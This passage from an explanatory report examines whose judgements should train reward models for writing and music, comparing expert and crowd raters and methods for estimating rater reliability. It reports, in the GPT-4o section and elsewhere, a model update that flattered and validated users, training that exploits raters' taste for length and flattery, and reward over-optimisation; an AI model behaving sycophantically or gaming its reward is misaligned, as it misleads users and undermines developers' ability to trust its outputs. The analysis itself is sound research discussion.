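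Saakyan and colleagues then had GPT-5 mark original and out-of-place expressions in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, experts had chosen between MFA writers' and AI imitations of famous authors. The other came from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Experts tended to prefer the passage with more expressions marked as original. The public leaned the same way, but the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance. Passages with more expressions marked as out of place did worse in the public vote, but these marks did not predict the experts' choices.

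One interpretation is that the public penalises odd phrasing that experts will accept, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 was bad at finding the expressions that experts considered out of place, scoring 13.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, so its marks may reflect what looks odd at a glance. The two sets also contained different kinds of text, and finding a clear effect in one and an unclear effect in the other doesn't establish that the judges differ. The expert set may not be new evidence either, because Chakrabarty is one of the authors and his main study's 150 prompted pairs, each judged by three experts, would also make 450 judgements.

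In the same paper's check of newer models, the odds that experts would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human writers published in the *New Yorker*. This suggests experts still saw a difference when those models wrote from a prompt, but each model supplied only five passages and only four experts judged them.

Public votes are easier to collect in bulk. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The sampling error is small with that many readers, but they chose to take the quiz themselves, and the total doesn't show whether those with literary training voted differently.

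A high public ranking may also be a poor guide to whether a model suits a particular user. In *Why AI writing is mid*, a researcher who trains language models reports that many of his colleagues think models with lower scores on tests such as LMArena fit their needs better. He also argues that pooling preferences suppresses quirks, and that training often exploits raters' weakness for length and flattery. A developer who wanted to climb a public ranking could exploit the same weaknesses by making answers longer and more agreeable without making them better. *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* warns that as the public becomes polarised over AI, people's votes may reflect their view of the technology more than their view of the text.

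### Do untrained judges reward cheap effects?

In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a general reason to distrust untrained judges. He builds on another blogger's analysis of stories by two language models, R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. Both models crammed their stories with "eyeball kicks", or flashy phrases. In one example, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor like amber. Many of these phrases join something abstract to something concrete, and they reuse a few images, such as echoes, shadows and heartbeats.

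Alexander attributes the style to limited ability under strong pressure to please. In his view, a model learns the tricks that are easiest to produce and that impress people who haven't seen them often. Experienced readers of the form have seen them too often and find them irritating. On this account, bad taste is the overuse of easy effects that nearly everyone likes at first. He assumes that minimally trained raters taught both models this style but offers no evidence about who rated their work.

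The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives this argument mixed support. General readers were far more tolerant than experts of machine-like prose, which fits the argument. But fine-tuning greatly weakened the link between clichés and AI text, and general readers' preference for the AI on quality then rose from 57% to 70%. If they had preferred the AI text because of its clichés, that preference should have weakened. Fine-tuning changed many other things as well, so this isn't a clean test. The general judges' stated reasons don't fit the argument well either, since they praised clarity more than dazzle.

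The argument is more persuasive about repetition, which none of these experiments measured. A reader may sincerely enjoy a striking phrase once, but someone who uses a chatbot every day will see the same kind of phrase hundreds of times. Raters in RLHF judge one comparison at a time, so they could vote honestly each time and still dislike the resulting model. To test this, the same readers would have to judge again after using the model for weeks.

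### The case for ordinary taste

Alexander also defends the people whose taste he has just described. If artists gave up every effect once experts tired of it, he argues, only a few geniuses could make art and only a few connoisseurs could enjoy it. He imagines a superintelligence that finds even the greatest human art tacky and admires only spheres that look featureless to people. Nobody would think this made human art worthless, so he asks why an ordinary reader should defer to a human expert who makes the same complaint. He also doubts that refined taste brings more pleasure, since his young daughter enjoys a song called "Choo Choo Train" more than he remembers enjoying anything. This challenges Levinson's argument that Hume's judges are worth listening to because they could lead other people to more rewarding works.

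Marco and colleagues likewise treat good writing as dependent on the reader, not as a standard that lay readers fail to meet. For many purposes, the general reader's priorities are also the sensible ones. *Why AI writing is mid*, whose author wants better prose from AI, says that literary writing would be worse for most of what he uses it for. Someone asking how to renew a passport, for example, is right to prefer the answer that is easier to follow.

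Pairs of general readers agreed on the quality of prompted text only 55% of the time, which complicates this defence. They should have agreed more often if they shared one taste that differed from the experts'. They more likely have many different tastes, or weak preferences that lean slightly the same way. A developer who wants to respect ordinary taste would therefore have to learn about individual readers or groups of them, not just follow the majority.

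### When users' approval decided a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that users had liked in tests but some expert testers had found slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because so much changed at once, this account doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

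OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the update. It ran A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The A/B tests and automated evaluations had good results, but the expert testers were uneasy. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the release on 25 April. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, and it later called the launch the wrong decision.

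The episode is weaker evidence for expert judgement than it first appears. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's account also does not include the number of launches where testers felt uneasy but nothing went wrong. Users helped reveal the fault too, because their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release.

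OpenAI could say that the approving users had been wrong because it had a standard that didn't depend on their votes. Its Model Spec, written beforehand, explicitly discourages sycophancy, whereas fiction has no such rule to check a model's behaviour against. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, which allows a few testers to outweigh a much larger number of satisfied users.

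## What happens when developers choose the critics in advance?

Developers can also decide in advance whose judgements go into the training data, or how much each group's judgements count. To do this, they need a prior belief about who the good critics are, but no algorithm to discover them.

### Hiring and screening raters

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. Neither quality is literary judgement, although 45.6% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, a category that includes requests for short stories. The team then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, so the contractors' judgements partly reflected what OpenAI had told them to value.

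The team also hired an unscreened comparison group from the same suppliers. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. People chosen for their sensitivity to different groups may well disagree more, so the lower agreement doesn't mean the screening failed. Some developers also test raters on questions with known answers, which is harder to do for poems.

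Outsiders often can't tell whom a developer chose. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, summarises what OpenAI published about its InstructGPT raters. About 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

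### Asking experts to fix the work

At Apple, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues chose more specialised critics. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), they recruited 21 professional designers to improve a model that writes the code for web pages. In earlier projects, designers who rated or compared pages had disagreed so often that their judgements made poor training data. Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem was the question designers were asked, because a designer who has to choose between two flawed pages can't say what is wrong with either or how to improve it.

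The researchers therefore let the designers write comments, sketch on a screenshot or revise the page directly, which produced about 1,500 annotations. They paired each improved page with the original and recorded the improved page as the preferred one. People agreed with these comparisons more often than with ordinary rankings, and models trained on the sketches and revisions did better than models trained on rankings. Human judges also rated the best model above GPT-5. The experiment compared ways of asking experts for feedback and did not compare experts with the public, but it suggests that a developer can recruit the right critics and still waste much of their knowledge by only asking them to rank pages.

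Edits are useful in writing for the same reason. Chakrabarty, who led the experiment with 28 writers and 516 general readers, had earlier helped to build a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by expert writers, with quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,000 of these pairs to train Writing Quality Reward Models. The most accurate version was trained jointly to pick the edited paragraph from a pair and to predict the score of a single paragraph. Across both tasks, and with each pair shown in both orders, the 1,000 edits gave 4,000 training examples.

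The team tested the models on 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The best model chose the preferred text 74.3% of the time, while GPT-4o, given no examples, did so 40.9% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than guessing largely because it chose AI writing where experts had chosen human writing. The 74.3% is a plain average over the five datasets, which differ greatly in size. Weighting every judgement equally would give about 70%.

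Part of the reward model's success may come from recognising AI prose. It scored 99.8% on the dataset where every pair set a human text against an AI one, but Pangram, an AI detector, scored 100%. Pairs in which people wrote both texts are harder and give better evidence. The reward model was right on 67.3% of these, while Pangram was close to chance, so the reward model must have learned something besides how to detect AI text.

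Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to improve new writing. GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and fine-tuned versions of the same models produced 20 edits of each. The team discarded edits that scored below the draft. Without seeing the scores, nine professional writers then ranked each draft alongside a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random edit 2.09 and the highest-scoring edit 1.58, where 1 is best. A random edit helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to select the edit. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

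These nine writers came from the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, and MFA students had edited the paragraphs used to train the model. The result shows that the model can predict what such writers like, including writers whose edits may not have been in its training data, but not that anyone else would notice an improvement.

### Expert feedback against crowd feedback

For comparison, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on public votes. *LitBench* uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The team paired 43,827 stories with less popular answers to the same prompt. To make the votes more meaningful, they required at least ten upvotes for every story and a gap of at least 25% in upvotes within each pair. The more popular story also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't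 have won just by being visible for longer. They balanced the pairs by length because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

Their reward models agreed with Reddit's votes on 78% of new pairs, against 73% for the best general-purpose language model they tried. Fein and colleagues also tried their best model on the five datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used, which allows a direct comparison:

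| Dataset | Texts compared | Whose judgement | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Expert | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | AI and AI, human and AI | Expert | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edits | Expert | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Human and human | Expert | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LMArena | AI and AI | Public | 51.0% | 53.8% |

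The expert-trained model is far ahead on the first three datasets, but much of that gap could come from the kind of text each model was trained on rather than from whose opinions it learned. The expert-trained model learned from AI drafts and their edits, while the Reddit model learned only from stories by people, a difference Fein and colleagues point out themselves. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, the two models were almost equally good at predicting expert judgement.

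Neither model did much better than guessing when predicting the public's votes on LMArena. These votes may be noisy, and they concern answers to all kinds of requests, so a model that learned about fiction from a forum has no special advantage. Still, the expert-trained model's low score gives developers a reason to doubt that following expert taste will please everybody.

Fein and colleagues also tested their model with readers. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories the model had ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the story ranked best 56.4% of the time, a small advantage given that the comparison should have been easy. Writers agreed with the expert-trained model more often, but they read different texts. In each test, the judges were similar to the people whose opinions had trained the model.

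In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into a short piece of music. One version learned from selected raters, who scored clips only for sound quality, and from an automatic measure of how well the music fitted the description. The other learned from 300,000 comparisons in which users heard two clips and could give one a trophy, without being told what to listen for.

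Excluding ties, judges preferred the first version to the original MusicLM 83% of the time and the second 74%. Both versions had an average rating of 3.54 out of 5. A third model, trained first on the raters' and automatic scores and then on the users' choices, beat both. The two sources of feedback evidently taught the model different things. These results don't compare expert taste with popular taste, though, because the raters had been told to ignore whether they liked the music, and a program supplied half of their version's reward.

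The judges in this experiment had more than six years' experience listening to varied styles. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge a "population gap" between these judges and the ordinary users whose choices trained the second version. Those users might have ranked the models differently. In a cleaner experiment, experts and general judges would compare the same outputs, researchers would train one model on each group's answers, and new members of both groups would judge both models without knowing which was which.

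### Choosing a jury

A developer who recruits critics commits to one set of them before training starts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) postpones the choice by predicting each rater's answer separately. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their race, gender and politics.

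Their network combines representations of the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to. It then predicts how that person would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what a subscriber will enjoy. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The program draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

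Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gave the same answer for everyone. A version given only each rater's groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement. If the same is true of literary judgement, a label such as "has an MFA" would leave out much of what distinguishes one judge from another.

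Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to compose juries for a social media site. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury matters. The experiment had no independent measure of toxicity, so it could not show whether the new classifications were better.

The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the invented example of the two poems, twelve general judges prefer A with an average probability of 0.6. Replacing two of them with experts lowers this to 0.525, and replacing three lowers it to 0.4875, so B wins. A developer can therefore see that the result depends on the third expert, but someone still has to decide whether that expert belongs on the jury.

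### A separate taste for each person

A reward model can also learn that people want different things. Barreto and colleagues give each output a list of features, φ, that all critics share, and each critic h a list of weights, w(h), for how much that critic values each feature. The chance that h prefers A to B is then

P(h prefers A to B) = σ(w(h) · (φ(A) − φ(B))),

where the dot means multiplying each feature difference by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that the features are clarity and strangeness, and that poem A is one point clearer while B is one point stranger. A reader with weights of 1 and −0.2 gets a total of 1.2 and prefers A with probability 0.77. A poet with weights of 0.3 and 1 gets −0.7 and prefers A with probability 0.33.

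The reliability number β can't describe this pair of critics properly because it depends on a single scale of quality. If poem A scores higher on that scale, the poet's β is negative, which means she systematically chooses the worse poem. Separate weights would instead describe her as valuing strangeness more.

Training infers the features and weights together from comparisons labelled with each rater's number, so nobody has to name the features. To serve a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated raters who cared about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. When the raters included pairs with opposite preferences, an ordinary reward model did no better than chance, while the feature-based model could still predict the choices of users who were not in its training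 data. In another test, with simpler qualities such as length and alliteration, they fitted the feature-based model to 30 comparisons from a simulated user and used it to choose among 40 answers. Excluding ties, its choice suited that user better than the ordinary model's 66% of the time.

These simulated raters never made mistakes, and their preferences followed exactly the kind of formula the model assumes. A harder test used eight existing reward models as the raters. With enough examples, the new model matched the ordinary one for some raters and clearly beat it for others. None of these experiments used human raters, whose tastes might change from day to day.

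### The cost of listening to fewer people

Giving some critics more weight makes the result depend on fewer people. Suppose that critics' judgements are independent and equally noisy. The average of n equally weighted judgements has a variance proportional to 1/n. With unequal weights w, the variance is proportional to Σw²/(Σw)², so the group is only as informative as this many equal critics:

effective number of critics = (Σw)² / Σw².

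If ten experts each have a weight of 10 and ninety other people each have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 190 and their squares to 1,090. The effective number of critics is 190²/1,090, or about 33. For an evenly divided question, the standard error of the result rises from 5 percentage points with a hundred equal critics to about 8.7. Using the ten experts alone would raise it to 15.8. The weight of 3 that was enough to make poem B win reduces the effective number only to 80.

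The loss is smaller if experts' judgements are less noisy than other people's, and giving them modest extra weight can then even improve accuracy. The loss is larger if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. When the errors of any two critics have a correlation of ρ, k equally weighted critics are equivalent to only k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts from similar writing programmes would be equivalent to fewer than three independent critics.

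Collecting more judgements from the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose that three of the ten experts cut nearly every adverb. In a larger, more varied group, people who like adverbs or don't notice them might offset this habit. Among only ten experts, text with fewer adverbs wins more comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher because nothing in the data distinguishes a personal habit from a principle of good prose. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards text that scores well, so the language model may drop adverbs even where those three experts would have kept them. A thousand more judgements from the same ten people would make the reward model more confident about this preference.

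A developer can look for the problem by testing the reward model on new critics as well as new texts. Ouyang and colleagues hired their second group of raters partly for this purpose. The new critics also need to come from outside the original circle, or they may share its habits. The nine writers who tested the expert-trained reward model were a fair check on the habits of individual editors but a weak one on the habits of MFA programmes.

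Cideron and colleagues saw something similar when they trained MusicLM on the sound-quality score alone. After 10,000 steps, the reward model trained on users' preferences began to give the music lower scores, even though its measured sound quality had improved. Training on the preferences of a large crowd of users didn't prevent over-optimisation either. It began within 2,000 steps, and further optimisation could make the music match its description much less closely. The users' reward model predicted their choices only 60% of the time, which left many errors that training could exploit.

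### Whose taste?

The more serious objection to choosing critics is that it imposes one group's taste on everyone who uses the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model is a clear example. To teach it about good human prose, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. No reader assigned these scores. The retrained model then gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and various language models, working from brief prompts, between 4.8 and 6.6. The team takes this as evidence that the model generalises, since it had seen only five of the prize-winners. But the results also reproduce a literary hierarchy that the team chose, even though they look like measurements. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books goes further, because the developer then chooses whose writing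 to copy as well as whose opinion to follow.

Gordon and colleagues reply that developers can't avoid choosing. Pooled feedback also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to rate the data, and in their dataset it was 74% White. They think developers should choose openly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks pooling is neutral, but an open choice can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues suggest letting the affected community agree on a jury, which works best when it is clear whom a decision affects. For example, most of the moderators gave more seats to groups that the comments had targeted. It is harder to tell whom a judgment of a poem affects, because a poem usually has no target and its readers may not exist yet.

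One idea from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences fairly, is to protect whoever would do worst. Barreto and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues that learns several groups' preferences, then trains one model by a "max-min" rule, which makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose ninety general judges rate three poems 8, 3 and 6 out of 10, while ten experts rate them 2, 9 and 5. The pooled averages are 7.4, 3.6 and 5.9, so the first poem wins. Under the max-min rule, the third poem wins because its lower rating is 5, compared with 2 and 3 for the others, even though neither group likes it best.

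This rule prevents a majority from simply overruling a minority. But it assumes that an 8 from one group means as much as an 8 from another, and the outcome depends on how the developer divides people into groups. It would also protect ten careless raters as much as ten experts. Because the rule aims to be fair to each group, it gives the experts a say without establishing that they judge poems better than the others.

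Personalised models avoid the compromise. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single model can please the majority every time or everybody about half the time, while a model adapted to each user's taste can do better for both groups. On this view, a developer needn't decide whether poets or general readers have better judgement, because each group can have the poems it prefers.

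The developer still makes choices. The features come from the original raters, so users can't adjust the weights to ask for something they care about if none of those raters noticed it. Barreto and colleagues also want limits on the features or weights to keep models in line with ethical norms and scientific consensus, and somebody has to set those limits. New users need a default before they have expressed any preferences, and a magazine that prints one poem for all its readers can't personalise it.

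Personalisation also uses a user's present taste as the standard, so it misses the chance for good critics to widen that taste, as Levinson thought they could. A model that learns from a reader's first 30 choices that she dislikes difficult poems will give her easy ones, even if she would have come to prefer difficult ones after a few months with a good teacher.

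## Can a reward model estimate each critic's reliability from the votes?

A developer who doesn't know in advance which critics to trust can try to estimate their reliability from the votes. But scoring the critics requires the right answers, and finding the right answers requires knowing which critics to trust. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for solving this problem. It starts with a guess at the answers, scores each critic against that guess, makes a new guess that gives the better critics more weight, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

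Suppose that X, Y and Z each compare the same ten pairs of stories. All three agree on three pairs. On the other seven, one critic disagrees with the other two: X once, Y twice and Z four times. If the first guess is the majority's choice, X scores nine out of ten, Y eight and Z six. Now take the pair on which X disagreed. If either story was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that X was right are

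(0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4) = 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5,

which is a probability of 0.6. X lost that vote by two to one, but X's choice is now the likelier answer. The method then scores the critics again, crediting X with 0.6 of a correct answer on that pair and Y and Z with 0.4 each. After doing the same for the other nine pairs, it puts X's accuracy at 0.89, Y's at 0.76 and Z's at 0.50. With these figures, the probability that X was right on the disputed pair rises to 0.72. Z is now no better than a coin and has almost no influence.

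The method had no answer key showing which stories were better. X earned a high score by usually agreeing with the other critics, and that score allowed X to overrule them once. A critic who usually disagreed with the others could not have overruled them.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for preference comparisons. It gives each critic a table of probabilities instead of a single accuracy. Each row covers one possible truth (A is better, B is better, or the two are tied) and shows how often the critic gives each answer in that case. The table can therefore reveal a critic who calls too many pairs a tie. Each round of the loop makes the recorded votes at least as probable as they were before, but the loop can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

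Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item, but preference data often have only one judge per pair, as most of the InstructGPT comparisons did. A reward model can still relate critics' votes to each other because it fits one set of scores to all of them. If one critic compares A with B and another compares B with C, both votes affect B's score. The learner can therefore check whether a critic tends to pick outputs that score well based on other critics' votes.

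### Two models of an unreliable critic

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds a chance of a reversed vote to the Bradley–Terry model. Write Δ for the score difference r(A) − r(B). The critic forms a preference in the usual way, reports it with probability q, and otherwise reports the opposite:

P(critic prefers A to B) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ).

The other model is the scaled form from the start of this report, P = σ(βΔ). Both models can describe a good critic (q or β near 1), a random one (q = 0.5 or β = 0), and one who systematically votes against the scores (q near 0 or β below 0).

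Crowd-BT and the scaled form differ in what they assume about easy comparisons. When A leads by one point, a Crowd-BT critic with q = 0.8 prefers A with probability 0.64, and a scaled critic with β = 0.5 does so with probability 0.62, so the two are hard to tell apart. When A leads by six points, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.95. Crowd-BT therefore suits a critic who sometimes clicks the wrong button, since that can happen on any pair. The scaled form suits a critic who misses small differences but notices large ones, such as a reader who can tell a good sonnet from greeting-card verse but not from a slightly better sonnet.

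Both models assume that a critic's reliability is the same on every subject. They also assume a single scale of quality, so they can only represent a critic with different taste as one whose votes are noisy or reversed.

In the scaled form, doubling every score and halving every β gives the same probabilities, so the learner has to fix the scale by convention. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the votes alone don't determine which end of the scale is good.

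### How much each vote should count

If the learner knew each critic's accuracy, and the critics made their mistakes independently, it could combine their votes exactly. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, use the standard rule that the best way to combine probabilities from independent sources is to multiply them. A critic who is right with probability q multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of

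log(q / (1 − q)).

A critic who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One strong critic therefore outweighs five weak ones, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. If the strong critic prefers A and five weak ones prefer B, A is the better output with probability 0.54. A sixth weak critic's vote for B lowers this to 0.44.

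The reliability β plays the same role in a reward model. Setting q = σ(βΔ) gives βΔ = log(q/(1 − q)), so β equals the log-odds weight when the scores differ by one point.

The formula gives a weight of zero to a critic who is right half the time, and −2.20 to one who is right 10% of the time. A vote for A from the second critic is as good a reason to choose B as a vote for B from a critic who is right 90% of the time. Yamagata and colleagues saw this in a small version of Pac-Man, where simulated trainers told the learner whether its moves were right or wrong. Once the learner had estimated both trainers' accuracies, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. With eight trainers of varied quality, all eight estimates converged on the true values. However, the learner could also see its score in the game, a source of evidence that isn't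 available for a poem.

### When critics share their mistakes

The six weak critics outweigh the strong one only if they judge independently. Suppose instead that on half of the pairs they all follow the same impression, perhaps because the longer text looks more thorough, and that this impression is right 60% of the time. On the other half they judge separately. Each critic is still right 60% of the time overall, but the probability that all six are right is now 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁶ = 0.323, and the probability that all six are wrong is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁶ = 0.202. Their unanimous vote for B therefore multiplies the odds of B by 1.6, rather than by 11.4 as it would if they were independent. Since the strong critic's vote multiplies the odds of A by 9, A is better with probability 0.85, but a learner that assumes independence picks B.

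Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of accuracy. Suppose the six critics always copy a leader who is right 60% of the time, while the strong critic judges alone and is right 90% of the time. The majority then always matches the leader, so the first round of Dawid and Skene's loop gives the six followers a perfect score. It gives the strong critic 58%, because she agrees with the leader only when both are right (0.9 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4). The loop therefore ranks the most accurate critic last. Later rounds strengthen this error, and more votes from the same seven people would not correct it.

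This is the same problem the artist has with the loyal circle. Paid raters usually work alone and rarely copy each other completely, but they read the same instructions and may all prefer long or flattering answers. Huang and colleagues also multiply the critics' probabilities as if the critics' errors were independent, so the resulting estimates have the same weakness.

### Trust, ignore or reverse

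The scaled model lets a learner estimate reliability while it trains the reward model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It builds on PEBBLE, an existing method for teaching simulated robots from preference comparisons, and changes only how the reward model learns. The only information it needs about the critics is an identity number for each.

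Each vote changes two things. It moves the scores of the two outputs, as in ordinary training, and it moves the critic's β by an amount proportional to

(y − σ(βΔ)) × Δ,

where y is 1 if the critic chose A and 0 if the critic chose B. The term in brackets is the difference between the vote and the model's prediction. The second factor makes the change larger when the scores are far apart, since a vote on a close pair says little about the critic.

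Suppose output A scores two points higher than output B and the critic's β is 0.5, so the model predicts a vote for A with probability 0.73. A vote for A raises β by 0.54 times the learning rate, and a vote for B lowers it by 1.46 times the learning rate. β therefore rises for a critic who always picks the higher-scoring output. For a critic who picks at random, β falls at first by an average of 0.46 times the learning rate per vote, and it keeps shrinking until it reaches zero, where the average change is also zero. For a critic who always picks the lower-scoring output, β keeps falling until it becomes negative, and the learner then treats that critic's vote for B as a vote for A.

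Estimating reliability this way requires scores that are already roughly right. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model with every score at zero and every critic at equal weight, so the first step pools all the feedback equally. Whichever side has more consistent voters sets the direction of the scores, and the model then rates critics who agree with that direction as more reliable than those who don't. The method therefore relies on the reliable-majority condition, that critics who follow the intended standard outnumber those who systematically oppose it.

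Three changes keep training stable. First, the method caps β, which would otherwise grow without limit for a consistent critic, and divides every β by the largest, so the most trusted critic has a weight of 1. Second, it weights each critic's influence on the scores by roughly the square of β, so a critic with half the top β has a quarter of the most trusted critic's influence. Third, it updates the scores and β separately, so the extra weighting doesn't affect the estimates of β.

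Squaring the weights improved performance in a walking task with two reliable critics, two random ones and one who voted backwards. The complete method reached a reward of about 950, but it stalled at about 550 without the squared weights. A version that used Crowd-BT's reversed-vote formula with the same reward network learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700. The comparison favours the scaled form, but the critics in these experiments were programs.

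### Results on simulated robots

In the main experiments, four simulated critics compared clips of a robot's behaviour. Three were reliable and the fourth voted backwards. In a task where a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, while a learner with access to the true reward succeeded every time. PEBBLE, which pools the votes, and MCP, which mixes comparisons together to dilute bad labels, both stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust's success rate. In a running task, TriTrust earned a reward of about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the other three. TriTrust also kept a high success rate when opening a door, where PEBBLE's fell sharply. The results are averages over ten runs of each method.

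When the fourth critic voted at random instead, every method learned the sweeping task and TriTrust's lead shrank. This fits the theory, because random votes partly cancel out while backward votes all push the scores the wrong way.

A single backward critic makes pooling fail, even though the better clip would still win 75% of the votes if the other three critics were always right. This may be because each pair had only one judge and the votes also influenced which behaviour the robot tried next. Early errors in the scores could therefore affect the clips that critics saw later. Hosseini and colleagues make a similar point about errors spreading through training. They also acknowledge that RIME and MCP were built for scattered bad labels, not for one critic who is always backwards, so the test suits TriTrust.

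No two critics in these tasks judged the same pair, and the only link between them was the shared reward network. The paper proves that votes can determine both scores and reliabilities, apart from scale and direction, but the proof requires some overlap between critics, so it doesn't cover these runs.

Few human critics would be consistently wrong about whether a robot is walking, but a poet may well like strange poems when most raters prefer clear ones. If the learner gives her a negative β, it treats her praise of a poem as evidence that the poem is bad. This is worse than ignoring her, because each vote she casts then makes the model worse by her standards.

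### Real workers and known answers

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested the scaled model on votes from real people. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, follows the same pattern as Dawid and Skene's loop, but it estimates scores instead of right answers. For each comparison, let d be the score of the item the critic chose minus the score of the item the critic rejected. The critic's reliability is then

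β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where κ is a number no larger than ¼ that the algorithm recalculates for each comparison in every round. If a critic judges four pairs whose scores differ by one point and picks the higher-scoring item three times, Σd is 2. With κ at ¼, β is 1. Picking it twice gives a β of zero, and picking it once gives −1. The algorithm then recomputes the scores with these reliabilities and starts again.

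In the first real dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, using 9,150 photographs. The subjects' actual ages were the correct answers. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the second dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, and standardised reading levels were the correct answers. Crowd-BT did best with 70.02%, followed by BoRaEM with 69.59% and the ordinary model with 68.04%.

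These gains are small partly because the people who collected the photographs had already removed workers who failed easy questions with known answers. Each photograph also appears in about 55 comparisons on average, so many individual mistakes would cancel out. The results suggest that estimating reliability adds little when a developer has screened the critics and collected plenty of votes. Each of the two models did better on one dataset, so the results don't settle which is better. BoRaEM was much faster, taking about 7 seconds on the photographs, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT. Shejole and colleagues note that Crowd-BT's inventors used questions with known answers to set its starting values.

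The advantage was larger when the team added simulated spammers to the photograph data. Some voted at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, the ordinary model's rankings got much worse, while those from BoRaEM and similar methods declined much less. This shows that the method can handle a lot of bad feedback if it is bad in one of these ways.

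### Learning reliability while fine-tuning a language model

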